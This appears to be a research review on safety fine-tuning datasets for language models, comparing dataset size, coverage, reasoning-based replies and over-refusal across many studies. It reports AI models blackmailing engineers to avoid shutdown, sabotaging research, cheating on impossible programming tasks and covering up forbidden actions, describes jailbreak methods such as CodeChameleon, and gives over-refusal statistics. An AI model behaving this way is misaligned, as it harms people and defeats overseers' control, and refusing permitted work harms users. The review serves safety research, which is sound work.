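Bianchi and colleagues ran the first well-known test of how many safety examples such a model needs. They trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, all early open models, on 20,000 general instructions plus 0, 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples.

Their test sets contained 100 malicious instructions, 178 instructions to produce hateful content, 40 on controversial topics such as vaccination, and 100 harmful questions. Another 100 asked the model to justify physically dangerous advice, such as shoving a potato into a car's exhaust pipe to reduce pollution. To score the answers, the researchers trained a second model on human ratings of harmfulness from 0 to 4. They also used OpenAI's content moderation service and read some of the answers themselves.

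When the model was trained without safety examples, 44 of the 50 answers to malicious instructions that the researchers read were unsafe. The average harmfulness score began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. The researchers say that adding about 3% safety data, or a few hundred examples, makes a large difference. General ability hardly changed. LLaMA 7B scored about 77% on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, with any number of safety examples from zero to 2,000.

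The scoring model was trained only on conversations in which people tried to provoke harm, so it also gave high harmfulness scores to ordinary helpful answers. Bianchi and colleagues retrained it with 2,000 helpful examples, and the curve still sloped downward. The content moderation scores showed the same pattern, so the main finding is probably sound for these models and for requests made openly. However, they did not test adversarial attacks or label the requests by type of harm, so the averages may hide categories in which a few hundred examples made little difference.

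A further experiment suggests that the form of a request matters as well as its topic. The researchers had made the safety dataset by turning questions into instructions. They then trained one model on the questions, one on the instructions and one on an even mixture. The model trained on questions became safer, but it still complied with malicious instructions more often than the other two. The questions and instructions covered the same harms, such as burglary and poisoning, so a count of harm categories would have scored the two sets equally.

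This suggests that what the model learned was partly tied to the form of the request. It doesn't refute the case for small datasets, because the mixture worked about as well as instructions alone, with no more examples. A developer can easily include both questions and instructions once someone notices the problem, but it is harder to say how many other differences of this kind exist.

### How STAR-1 arrived at 1,000 examples

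*STAR-1* (2025) applied the small-dataset approach to reasoning models. It started with five unusually unsafe models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were smaller models trained to imitate R1's reasoning. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study of 32 models, found that post-training and distillation can systematically weaken safety.

The researchers had reduced 529,816 requests to 40,961 by removing repetitions. Getting from there to 1,000 took four steps.

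1. **Sorting.** GPT-4o assigned each request to one or more of eight categories: harassment and hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, criminal behaviour, misinformation, privacy, and intellectual property.
2. **Writing the replies.** For each category, the researchers wrote a policy that stated its aim and the rules for responding. DeepSeek-R1 received the request with the relevant policy, reasoned about which rules applied, and answered. When a user wanted to find witnesses in order to threaten them, for example, the reasoning cited the rule on harassment and the answer was a refusal.
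3. **Scoring.** GPT-4o rated each example from 0 to 10 on safety, on whether it used only the relevant rules, and on the soundness of the reasoning. The researchers kept only those with a 10 on all three, which left 2,368, or about 6%.
4. **Balancing.** They then removed examples from over-represented sources and categories, one at a time, until 1,000 remained.

The rule for the last step gives each example $x$ a discard score. If $p_s(x)$ is the share of the current set that comes from the same source as $x$, and $p_c(x)$ is the share in the same category, the score is normally their product:

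$$P(x) = p_s(x)\,p_c(x).$$

An example's score is its source's share of the set multiplied by its category's share, or zero if either share is below a threshold, presumably the average share for a source or a category. The researchers remove the example with the highest score first and recalculate the shares after each removal. Suppose one source supplies 40% of the set and one category makes up 25%. An example that belongs to both scores 0.10. An example from the same source in a category with only 5% scores zero, because the rule protects categories with few examples.

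This rule balances the data only across listed sources and categories. Two examples with the same source and category always get the same score, even if one is an ordinary phishing request and the other is the only request about telephone fraud. Balancing the sources also achieves less than it seems to, because the sources aren't independent. The researchers report that eight of the 18 collections draw directly or indirectly on data from one company, Anthropic.

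The researchers wanted only harms that people agree on, so they had already excluded requests that fitted none of the eight categories, including politically controversial ones that countries treat differently. This is sensible for a first dataset, but it means the claim of "comprehensive and consistent coverage" applies only to uncontested harms.

### What the comparisons isolate

The researchers trained each model for five passes through the data, which took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards for an 8B model. They compared these models with ones trained on *SafeChain* (2025), whose examples also include written-out reasoning but don't cite specific policies. The figures below are the percentages of answers that Llama Guard classified as safe, averaged over four sets of harmful requests.

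| Training data | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 35.8 | 45.4 |
| SafeChain, 1,000 chosen at random | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3 | 70.6 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 with lower scores | 76.0 | 83.9 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 with top scores | 90.3 | 93.3 |

Dataset size mattered little in this comparison. Training on the full SafeChain set gave results only four or five points better than training on a random fortieth of it, and STAR-1, a different kind of set with 1,000 examples, did far better than either. Across all five models, STAR-1 raised the share of safe answers by an average of 40 points and lowered scores on reasoning tests by about one point.

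Much of that 40-point gain reflects how unsafe the distilled models were to begin with. Ordinary chat versions of the 1.5B and 7B models, which had been through their makers' safety training, scored 81.6% and 80.7%. STAR-1's advantage over them is about 9 and 13 points, which is still impressive for 1,000 examples.

The cause of STAR-1's lead over SafeChain is less certain, because the two datasets differ in their requests, their policies and the way the reasoning was written. The comparison between top-scored and lower-scored examples is better controlled, since both sets came from the same pool and procedure. It suggests that better replies add roughly 9 to 14 points, but the requests in the two sets still differ. GPT-4o may have given perfect scores mostly to clear-cut cases, and models may learn more from those.

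In the cleanest experiment, the researchers kept every request and every final answer but deleted the reasoning in between. The share of safe answers fell from 90.3% to 54.1% for the 1.5B model, from 93.3% to 79.2% for the 7B model, and from 94.6% to 89.5% for the 8B model. The two versions of the dataset would score the same on any measure of coverage based on requests, but the version with reasoning made the smallest model far safer.

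Deleting the reasoning from the examples had the opposite effect on ordinary chat models. LLaMA-3.1-8B gave 91.4% safe answers after training on the full examples and 97.7% after training on the answers alone. Each type of model did better when trained on replies in the format it already used, as we would expect if the examples bring out an ability the model already has.

None of these experiments tests diversity, which *STAR-1* lists first among its three principles. The original appendix shows that filtering made the spread of categories and sources more even. But neither it nor the main text reports a model trained on 1,000 top-scored examples that nobody had balanced. The dataset may owe some of its success to its breadth, or none. (Whether even sampling across categories makes models safer is a question other researchers have tested directly.)

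### Overlap between training and test data

STAR-1 draws on 18 public collections, so it could easily contain some of the requests that researchers later use to test it. One of those collections, WildJailbreak, a large set of plain and disguised requests, is also one of STAR-1's four tests. The researchers removed training requests that shared a run of eight words with a test question, used vocabulary too similar to one, or had an embedding similarity to one above 0.7. This should have eliminated copies and light rewordings, but the remaining requests may still share patterns produced by the program that generated WildJailbreak.

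The overlap probably doesn't explain the lead over SafeChain, which also takes its requests from WildJailbreak. On that test, the 7B model scored 87.6% after training on STAR-1 and 69.2% after training on all of SafeChain. If familiarity with the collection were the main reason for the higher score, SafeChain should have done at least as well.

A more basic problem with using the scores to measure coverage is that all eight categories were in the training data, and the tests contain mostly familiar kinds of harm. The results are good evidence that 1,000 examples can make a model refuse new requests of the kinds it has seen, but they provide no evidence about how it handles other kinds. To find out, researchers have to leave whole categories out of training and test the model on them.

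### A retest with disguised requests

Only one of the four tests in *STAR-1*, WildJailbreak, consists of disguised requests, so its averages mostly reflect plain ones. Wu and colleagues retested the dataset in January 2026 on two 14B reasoning models, using two sets of plain requests and six kinds of disguise. They compared it with their own method, STAR-S, in which a model repeatedly trains on its own reasoning about a set of safety rules. These are the percentages of safe answers:

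| | DeepSeek model, plain | DeepSeek model, disguised | Qwen3, plain | Qwen3, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 60.4 | 21.9 | 93.6 | 20.8 |
| Rules in the prompt, no training | 99.9 | 84.4 | 100 | 83.8 |
| SafeChain | 79.3 | 58.1 | 76.6 | 23.7 |
| STAR-1 | 98.6 | 56.6 | 99.6 | 62.5 |
| STAR-S | 99.9 | 93.6 | 100 | 94.2 |

The claim that about a thousand examples are enough holds up very well on plain requests. The two models are also larger than those in the earlier comparison, and one is not distilled from R1. SafeChain made Qwen3 worse at refusing plain requests, so training on a large dataset can make a model less safe as well as waste effort.

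After training on STAR-1, both models still gave harmful answers to about 40% of disguised requests, but the rate varied widely by type of attack. Both models resisted more than 99% of DeepInception attacks, which wrap a request in layers of imagined scenes. Against CodeChameleon attacks, which encrypt the request and place it inside a programming task, one model resisted only 24% and the other 13%.

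The retest by Wu and colleagues replicated the improvement from STAR-1 but not the high final score. *STAR-1* reported 92.8% safe answers on WildJailbreak after training, while Wu and colleagues found 73.3% for the same DeepSeek model. They used different prompts and a different judge, and the untrained model also scored far lower in their test (31%, against 60% in the original). The gain from STAR-1 was 42 points in the retest and 33 in the original.

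The row for rules in the prompt is the most troubling for the small-dataset argument because it shows that both models could already resist most of these disguises when reminded of the rules. Training on STAR-1 brought out nearly all of that ability for plain requests but much less of it for disguised ones. So the models do seem to have the knowledge already, as the argument assumes, but a thousand examples were not enough to make them use it everywhere.

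STAR-S did much better, with 5,000 safety examples and 1,000 general ones. The number of examples is not the only difference, because its requests came from WildJailbreak's training data and its examples include flawed openings that the model has to correct. Even a simpler version, trained once on reasoning the model wrote while it could see the rules, reached 81% and 87% on disguised requests. Nobody has yet tested whether size itself matters here by comparing 1,000 and 5,000 examples with everything else held constant.

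If training on a small dataset can bring out safe behaviour, a little more training might suppress it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews evidence that further training on a few harmful examples can undo a model's safety, and describes safety learned after pretraining as shallow. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, more cautiously finds that the evidence fits this description in some models and settings but does not show that post-training changes only style. This fragility is a good reason to protect a model from later training. It is weaker evidence that the original dataset was too small, since safety learned from far more examples might be just as easy to undo.

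### The price in refused harmless requests

A model trained only on harmful requests with refusals can do just as well in training by refusing whatever contains words like "kill" or "break into" as by understanding the request. In the experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, LLaMA 7B trained with 2,000 safety examples wrongly treated more than half of 50 harmless questions, such as where to shoot a photo, as unsafe. The 20,000 general instructions in its training data didn't prevent this, presumably because few of them looked dangerous.

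The 50 questions came from an early version of *XSTest* (2023), which became a standard test of over-refusal. The test has 250 safe prompts, 25 of each of ten types. The types include words with two meanings ("shoot a photo"), figures of speech ("kill time") and harmless targets ("kill weeds"). It also has 200 unsafe prompts, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible. The unsafe prompts are necessary because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

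STAR-1 had the same fault, and its makers tried to correct it by adding near-misses. GPT-4o rewrote each of the 1,000 harmful requests as a harmless one with similar wording. For example, breaking into a house became breaking into a locked Excel spreadsheet. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers, and 915 examples passed a quality check. After training on these examples as well, two models averaged 78.1% on XSTest, up from 68.9%, with a full answer counted as 1 and a partial refusal as one half. But their average share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

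The researchers call this a modest compromise. For every 1,000 harmless requests of this misleading kind, the models gave the equivalent of 92 more full answers. For every 1,000 harmful requests, they gave 37 more harmful answers than the previous 60, an increase of more than half. That trade-off is probably worth making for a homework helper, which gets many innocent questions about things like killing processes and few harmful ones, but it might not be for a service that attracts skilled attackers.

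The trade-off may be milder in larger models. Wu and colleagues found relatively low over-refusal in their 14B models after STAR-1 training. Li and colleagues' mixed dataset, half of it harmless requests that look suspicious, also reduced over-refusal by more than it increased harmful answers. Later researchers seem to have accepted that such requests belong in the training set. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) includes STAR-1's harmless examples when using the dataset as a baseline, for a total of about 2,000 examples.

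The near-misses also have a coverage problem. The instructions to GPT-4o required that the rewritten requests not appear suspicious or raise any ethical concern. The resulting examples, such as a baking soda volcano in place of a bomb, are plainly harmless despite their wording. They teach the model to ignore alarming words, which many XSTest prompts test. They don't include requests about dangerous subjects where a good reply depends on who is asking and why, such as a nurse asking what dose of a drug is fatal or a novelist asking how a character might have poisoned a rival.

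## The case for teaching principles instead of listing harms

The nurse's question about a fatal dose is hard to cover with examples, because a poisoner could ask it in the same words. The two cases differ in the purpose of the question and in how much the answer would help someone do harm. Supporters of teaching principles want a dataset to teach these considerations directly. A model that has learned why it shouldn't help someone cheat a pensioner could apply that reason to the telephone script about a grandson's bail, or to a fraud that nobody had invented when the developer wrote the data. The developer still has to cover the reasons, but a list of them should be much shorter than a list of harms.

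How much a model learns about why it should refuse depends on what the developer writes. In the plainest design, a request for a phishing email is paired with only a refusal, and the model has to infer from many such pairs what they have in common. Another design, used in STAR-1, adds reasoning that cites a written policy before the reply, so the example also contains the rule against impersonating people for money. The most indirect design uses no harmful requests and instead trains the model on documents about the values it should have, stories about AI systems that live up to them, or conversations in which it advises someone with an ethical problem.

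### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company used the policy-citing design for its o-series reasoning models, such as o1. In earlier methods, developers used written rules to decide which reply was better, but the model was trained only on the verdicts and had to infer the rules from them. OpenAI thought this was inefficient and led to badly drawn boundaries. The new method had four steps.

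1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Show it safety-related requests together with the relevant part of the written policy, and have it reason about the policy before answering. A judge model that can see the policy filters the results.
3. Delete the policy text from the examples and fine-tune the model on the rest, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises answering and the judge model scores each answer.

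This is in effect an attempt to make permanent the improvement that Wu and colleagues got by putting rules in the prompt. In one published sample, a user encodes a request for payment methods the police can't trace and tells the model not to print the decoded message. The model decodes the request in its reasoning, identifies the trick, recalls the policy and refuses.

OpenAI reported "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", meaning situations unlike the training data. It also found that o1 was better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time at both resisting disguised harmful requests and answering harmless ones. However, o1 could reason at length before answering and GPT-4o could not, so this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of knowing the policy from the benefit of time to think. The policy text was also tailored to safety categories, so the model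 would have had no dedicated text to learn for a harm outside them.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

A model can reason carefully about a policy that draws the line in the wrong place. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from o3, another OpenAI model. o3 supplied the electrical details for setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when a user phrased the request as an engineering calculation, but refused when the request began with "Tell me how to". Its training had concentrated on whether a request looked malicious, and the engineering calculation didn't.

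Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, rewards the model according to what its answer contains. One score, $s$, measures how well the answer complies with the safety policy, and another, $h$, measures how helpful it is. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h\,s.$$

Suppose a detailed answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, which gives it a reward of 0.45. A general overview with scores of 0.6 and 1 gets 0.6, and a curt refusal with scores of 0.1 and 1 gets 0.1. A refusal can get a higher reward if it includes an explanation and a safe alternative, because the helpfulness score counts both.

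Teaching principles instead of listing harms could reduce how much a dataset needs to cover. People can invent endless pretexts for asking about a firing circuit, but the dangerous details in the answer are much the same each time.

To test safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, giving both the same amount of safety training and changing only its type. They collected four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on plainly harmless or malicious ones.

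That is good evidence about requests with unclear intent but weaker evidence about harms nobody listed, because every prompt still had a safety category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, with its own policy. The graders also used these policies, so they would not have counted a harm that the policies omitted.

### "Teaching Claude Why"

The best evidence for the indirect design comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In 2025, the company showed that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this behaviour in Claude 4 mainly to a gap in coverage. Nearly all of the model's safety training was ordinary chat, but in these scenarios it acted as an agent, reading emails and using software tools.

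The researchers suggest that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on expectations from its pretraining data, which includes science fiction about treacherous AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of the name Claude.

Their main test averaged results across three kinds of fictional dilemma, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas, then on conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. Dataset sizes are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

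| Added training data | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with replies that avoid the misconduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with replies that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers got the more thoughtful replies by giving the model that wrote them extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training. Both sets of replies avoided the misconduct, so the difference came from how they avoided it. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with every dataset cut to exactly 8,000 transcripts and got similar results, so the number of transcripts doesn't explain the difference in those comparisons.

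In a published example of the advice data, a power grid's head of cybersecurity asks whether to let automated defences act on more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the risks but declines to name a threshold, because that decision belongs to people who know the grid. The example is roughly 850 words long. At that length, 3 million tokens would be two to three thousand conversations, which is a small safety dataset.

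The quality of the replies mattered far more than the requests. Claude had rewritten each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added data. As with STAR-1's reasoning, a coverage score based on requests would not have reflected the difference.

The researchers also used an automated audit that tests for many other kinds of misconduct. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misalignment on these held-out measures. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. The researchers therefore regard direct training as risky, because it improves the test score without making the model much safer elsewhere, which leaves the test less useful for detecting problems.

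However, the advice data was closer to the test than its format suggests. The program that generated it started from a summary of the problem, which described a model willing to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and selected relevant principles from the constitution. The users' dilemmas often involve breaking norms or evading oversight to reach a reasonable goal. The result shows that training a model on advice can change how it acts, but in this case someone had identified the harm before the data was generated.

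In an even less direct approach, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on invented articles, podcasts and papers discussing the constitution, and on fiction about AI systems following it. A large mixture of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. This method needed much more text than the advice data did. One collection of over 300 million tokens, a hundred times the size of the advice data, still left a blackmail rate of 25%.

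More varied training data also helped. The researchers added descriptions of software tools the model didn't need, and more varied background instructions, to ordinary harmful requests. Training with these additions improved behaviour on the dilemmas slightly but significantly faster, although the users' requests were the same. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that developers need both principles and diverse data.

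Another possible explanation for the success of the better replies is that the trained model may pick up tendencies of whichever model wrote the examples, even when the examples look harmless. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied blackmail in a version of Google's Gemini that had received only supervised fine-tuning. For some small sets of prompts, the behaviour persisted when the prompts were removed from the training data but stopped when a different model wrote the replies. Anthropic's extra instructions changed the writing model's behaviour as well as the reasons it gave. Deleting the stated reasons from the best replies, while keeping the decisions, would help to separate the effects of these two changes.

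### Success on some tests and failure on others

Seven months after "Teaching Claude Why", Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also cited attacks by AI systems, including Claude, on real people and computer systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

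Both assessments can be true. Lindsey describes what often happens, while Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and found some that carried over to other tests. They also found clear cases of poor generalization, such as the direct training that didn't improve audit results. Anthropic had used the successful techniques on every production model since Opus 4.5, presumably including the models in the recent incidents, so the techniques evidently didn't cover everything. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their tests could not rule out harmful behaviour in other scenarios.

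Results from OpenAI are mixed too. Its March 2026 paper, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, compares three models. The first trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose to behave well, which also explain why the AI avoided the alternative. The second trained on the same number of documents about AI systems that misbehave, and the third trained on neither set. All three then received training in reasoning but no safety training.

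The documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios. But on most of the more realistic chat tests, the models trained on documents about good behaviour scored about the same as those trained on documents about bad behaviour, and across the agent tests the three models did not differ significantly on average. The documents about good behaviour did help in a blackmail scenario, one of two exceptions among the chat tests. Testing only that scenario would have made the training look successful. Blackmail is also part of the main test in "Teaching Claude Why", so that paper's separate audits are more persuasive evidence than its main test.

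A later experiment at OpenAI was much more successful. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote conversations that called for 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 domains from law to engineering. These conversations made up 5% of a model's reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better than one with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independent tests, and its average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three.

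The researchers then used only conversations about health. This dataset would have covered a list of topics very poorly, but the resulting model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

A model trained on the full set of conversations, but rewarded for general helpfulness instead of the traits, showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests. Rewarding the traits produced significant improvement on seven. The topics and situations were identical, so the difference must have come from what the training rewarded.

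This supports the view that the standard matters more than the range of topics, but it doesn't quite make the case for teaching reasons. The model learned from scores that a grader gave its answers using written criteria. That is close to the arrangement OpenAI had criticised in 2024, in which the model has to work out the standard for itself, yet the behaviour spread widely.

Training against specific, measured failures can also generalize, at least when developers select the method on more than one test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten failures, including deception and compliance with disguised requests. The agents looked for training methods that improved several safety benchmarks at once. The best methods also worked on a benchmark kept out of the search and in longer conversational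 audits.

### Gaps in the principles

A written policy can omit things just as a list of harms can. Safe-completion training required a new policy as well as a new reward. Under OpenAI's old policy on wrongdoing, the response depended on whether a request sought "advice or instructions". Under the new one, it depends on whether the answer would make the harm materially easier. The new policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, but not detailed guidance. More examples citing the old policy would have taught the model the old rule more thoroughly.

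In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes getting a model to follow a fixed set of rules, which deliberative alignment helps with, from choosing rules that people would want it to follow. A reader's comment on the post adds that a rule against causing some harm doesn't specify what the model should do when an action has a small chance of causing that harm, or when every available action breaks some rule.

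More general principles cover more cases but give less guidance on each. "Avoid serious harm" applies to almost everything, but it leaves the nurse's question to the model's judgment. A developer can at least check a set of principles the same way as a list of harms, by counting the examples for each. The advice data came from a list of principles, with several types of situation for each one.

A model might also learn to recite a principle without applying it. Kutasov and colleagues tested this and found that models with better recall of the constitution also blackmailed less. This is encouraging, but the models had trained on different amounts of text about the constitution, and more text could have independently improved recall and reduced blackmail. In some of their experiments, later reinforcement learning improved recall without improving answers to open-ended questions about values.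 Models also answered these questions differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap remained in Opus 4.5.

The largest gap in the evidence for ordinary safety datasets is that these experiments mostly measure a model's own misconduct. In the blackmail scenario, nobody asks the model for anything harmful. It has a goal and an opportunity, and the right course is fairly clear. A request for chemistry help can be much harder to judge, because the model must decide how much detail is safe to give a stranger. Lessons about honesty might help with such requests if different kinds of harmful answer share internal mechanisms, but that needs to be tested separately.

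### What a direct comparison would need

*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* and its workshop version, *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* (2025), come closer to addressing the question for harmful requests. They compare training on direct refusals with training on reasoning that follows written guidelines. The researchers report that refusal training leads models to rely on superficial shortcuts, while reasoning with guidelines significantly improves generalization to unfamiliar attacks.

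They also found that refusal-trained models did much better when the test counted the best of several answers. They concluded, much as *R1-ACT* did, that the models had safety knowledge they didn't use consistently. But this measure is generous, because a model that answers safely only 20% of the time would still pass 89% of the time if it had ten independent tries.

To find out whether giving reasons can replace covering a wide range of harms, researchers would have to vary the requests as well as the replies. They could build four datasets of 1,000 examples each from the same eight harm categories. Two datasets would spread their requests evenly over all eight categories, and the other two would use only two of the categories. In each pair, one dataset would contain plain refusals and the other would contain refusals with reasons. The researchers would then train a model on each dataset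 and test all four models on requests from two further categories that none of the datasets contained.

If $B$ is the share of safe answers after training on the balanced set and $C$ the share after training on the concentrated one, the quantity of interest is

$$I = (B_{\text{plain}} - C_{\text{plain}}) - (B_{\text{reasons}} - C_{\text{reasons}}).$$

Suppose balance raises the share from 60% to 80% with plain refusals, but only from 85% to 90% with reasons. Then $I$ is 15 percentage points, so reasons have replaced some of the benefit of breadth. If $I$ is near zero, breadth helps about as much with reasons as without them, and developers should want both.

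The same model should write all the replies, given what Engels and Nanda found. The policy must not mention the two test categories, or the model would have learned about them. Replies with reasons are longer, so the researchers would need to run the comparison twice, once with equal numbers of examples and once with equal numbers of tokens. The test should include disguised requests and measure over-refusal, and it must be hard enough that no model scores close to 100%. Otherwise breadth would appear not to matter only because the models had no room to improve.

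## Whether coverage scores predict safer models

If the argument for broad safety datasets is right, a dataset with a higher coverage score should produce a safer model than a lower-scoring one of the same size with equally good replies. Experiments that come close to this comparison usually find that better coverage helps a little, and often that adding examples or changing the replies helps more.

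### Balancing the harm categories

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*, tested the value of balance most directly. Their paper is the published version of *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, which claimed that broad coverage is critical. They trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples, all from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. That dataset has no category labels, so they used a language model to assign each example to one or more harm categories, using definitions from BeaverTails.

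The researchers then compared several ways of picking examples. Random sampling ignores the categories, while stratified sampling takes the same number from each. A third method picks the most typical examples. It averages the embeddings $E(d)$ of all the examples $D_c$ in a category to find the category's centre,

$$\bar v_c = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{d \in D_c} E(d),$$

and takes the examples with the highest cosine similarity to it.

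They also tried choosing only from refusals of harmful instructions. The dataset contains other kinds of examples, such as an instruction to demonstrate how to cook something and a needless refusal to research the laws on store robberies. In a trial with 50 examples of each kind, refusals of harmful instructions made the model safest.

Bianchi and colleagues used a scoring model to rate answers to 700 harmful requests on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4. A model trained without any safety examples averaged 2.37.

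| Safety examples | Random | Stratified | Stratified, refusals only | Nearest the centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 ± 0.06 | 2.13 ± 0.05 | 2.07 ± 0.04 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 1.84 ± 0.09 | 1.82 ± 0.20 | 1.59 ± 0.13 | 1.52 |
| 150 | 1.48 ± 0.11 | 1.32 ± 0.06 | 1.19 ± 0.14 | 1.23 |
| 250 | 0.95 ± 0.09 | 0.88 ± 0.07 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.95 |
| 350 | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.81 |
| 500 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.61 ± 0.06 | 0.71 |
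| 1,000 | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.53 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.04 | 0.60 |

The ranges for random and stratified sampling overlap at every size, though only barely at 150. But stratified sampling scored better at six of the seven sizes and tied at the other. If balance made no difference, all six differences would go in the same direction only about 3% of the time, so balance probably helps a little.

Adding examples lowered the score much more than balancing them did. Going from 150 to 250 random examples lowered it by 0.53, while balancing the 150 lowered it by 0.16, about as much as 30 extra examples would at that rate. By 500 examples, balancing had no measurable effect.

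Restricting the choice to refusals took off another 0.13 at 150 examples. With both changes, the range is clearly below the range for random sampling at 100 and 150 examples, but not at larger sizes. Some of this gain may come simply from having more harmful instructions, because the restriction replaces harmless ones with them. The comparison also doesn't include refusals picked at random, so we can't tell how much balance adds once every example is a refusal.

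The results for typical examples are hard to explain with measures of spread. Examples near the centre of a category are probably more alike than random ones, yet they did better than random ones at 50 to 150 examples and worse from 350 onwards. Perhaps a few typical examples teach a category quickly and further ones mostly repeat them. These differences are less certain because the researchers ran the method only once at each size, as it always picks the same examples.

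A second test, SALAD-Bench, gave similar results with a different taxonomy. With 150 examples, the attack success rate was 27.4% for random sampling, 23.4% for stratified sampling and 20.4% for stratified refusals. With 500, the three rates were within one percentage point. Stratified refusals also beat random examples on four other models at sizes of 50 and 100, but that comparison changes both balance and reply type.

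The paper's headline figure, a 41% reduction in harmfulness, compares 100 carefully chosen examples with none. A hundred random examples gave a reduction of 22%. (The abstract says the chosen examples add 0.05% to the training data, but 100 out of 20,000 is 0.5%.) The results support the claim that coverage matters, at least for very small sets. They don't support reading "not just volume" to mean that coverage matters more than volume.

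Even differences larger than these ranges should be read with some caution. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 versions of two models and found that changes in the training set-up often shift safety scores substantially. The choice of test can also reverse a conclusion. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), training an 8B Llama model on mathematics problems made it much less harmful on one benchmark and more harmful on another.

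### Choosing examples or adding more

Li and colleagues found a larger benefit when they chose 1,200 examples that added the most new safety features per word. Compared with random selection, this lowered the average share of harmful answers from 21.8% to 14.7% on disguised requests and from 4.4% to 3.0% on plain ones. Both rates fell by about a third, so most of the absolute reduction came from disguised requests, where harmful answers were more common.

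Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers trained the same model on 2,400 random examples from the same pool. It gave harmful answers to 3.1% of requests, compared with 8.9% for the best selection of 1,200. Doubling the number of random examples therefore seems to have reduced harmful answers more than the best way of choosing 1,200 did, although the two figures come from separate experiments whose settings may differ. The model trained on the larger set also refused 48% of harmless requests in tests of over-refusal. The researchers report no such figure for the selection experiment, so it is unclear how much of the extra safety came from refusing more requests of every kind.

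### Several scores and seven datasets

Comparing selection methods within one pool gives little evidence about whether a developer can use published scores to choose between two existing datasets. Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *TRIDENT*. They measured seven datasets for variety of wording, harmful intent and disguise, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 examples from each. To measure variety of intent, they used GPT-4o-mini to sort the requests into 100 categories and calculated the entropy, which is higher when the requests are spread more evenly.

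The attack success rates below are averages over five tests built by other researchers. They count only answers with the worst possible harm rating. Before training, the average was 32.8%.

| Training data | Entropy of intents | Source of replies | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttaQ | 5.08 | *TRIDENT* | 11.8% |
| AART | 5.19 | *TRIDENT* | 10.2% |
| SafeRLHF | 5.25 | Original dataset | 14.8% |
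| WildBreak | 5.49 | *TRIDENT* | 8.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 5.51 | Original dataset | 27.8% |
| WildChat | 5.56 | *TRIDENT* | 15.6% |
| TRIDENT-Edge | 6.21 | *TRIDENT* | 6.2% |

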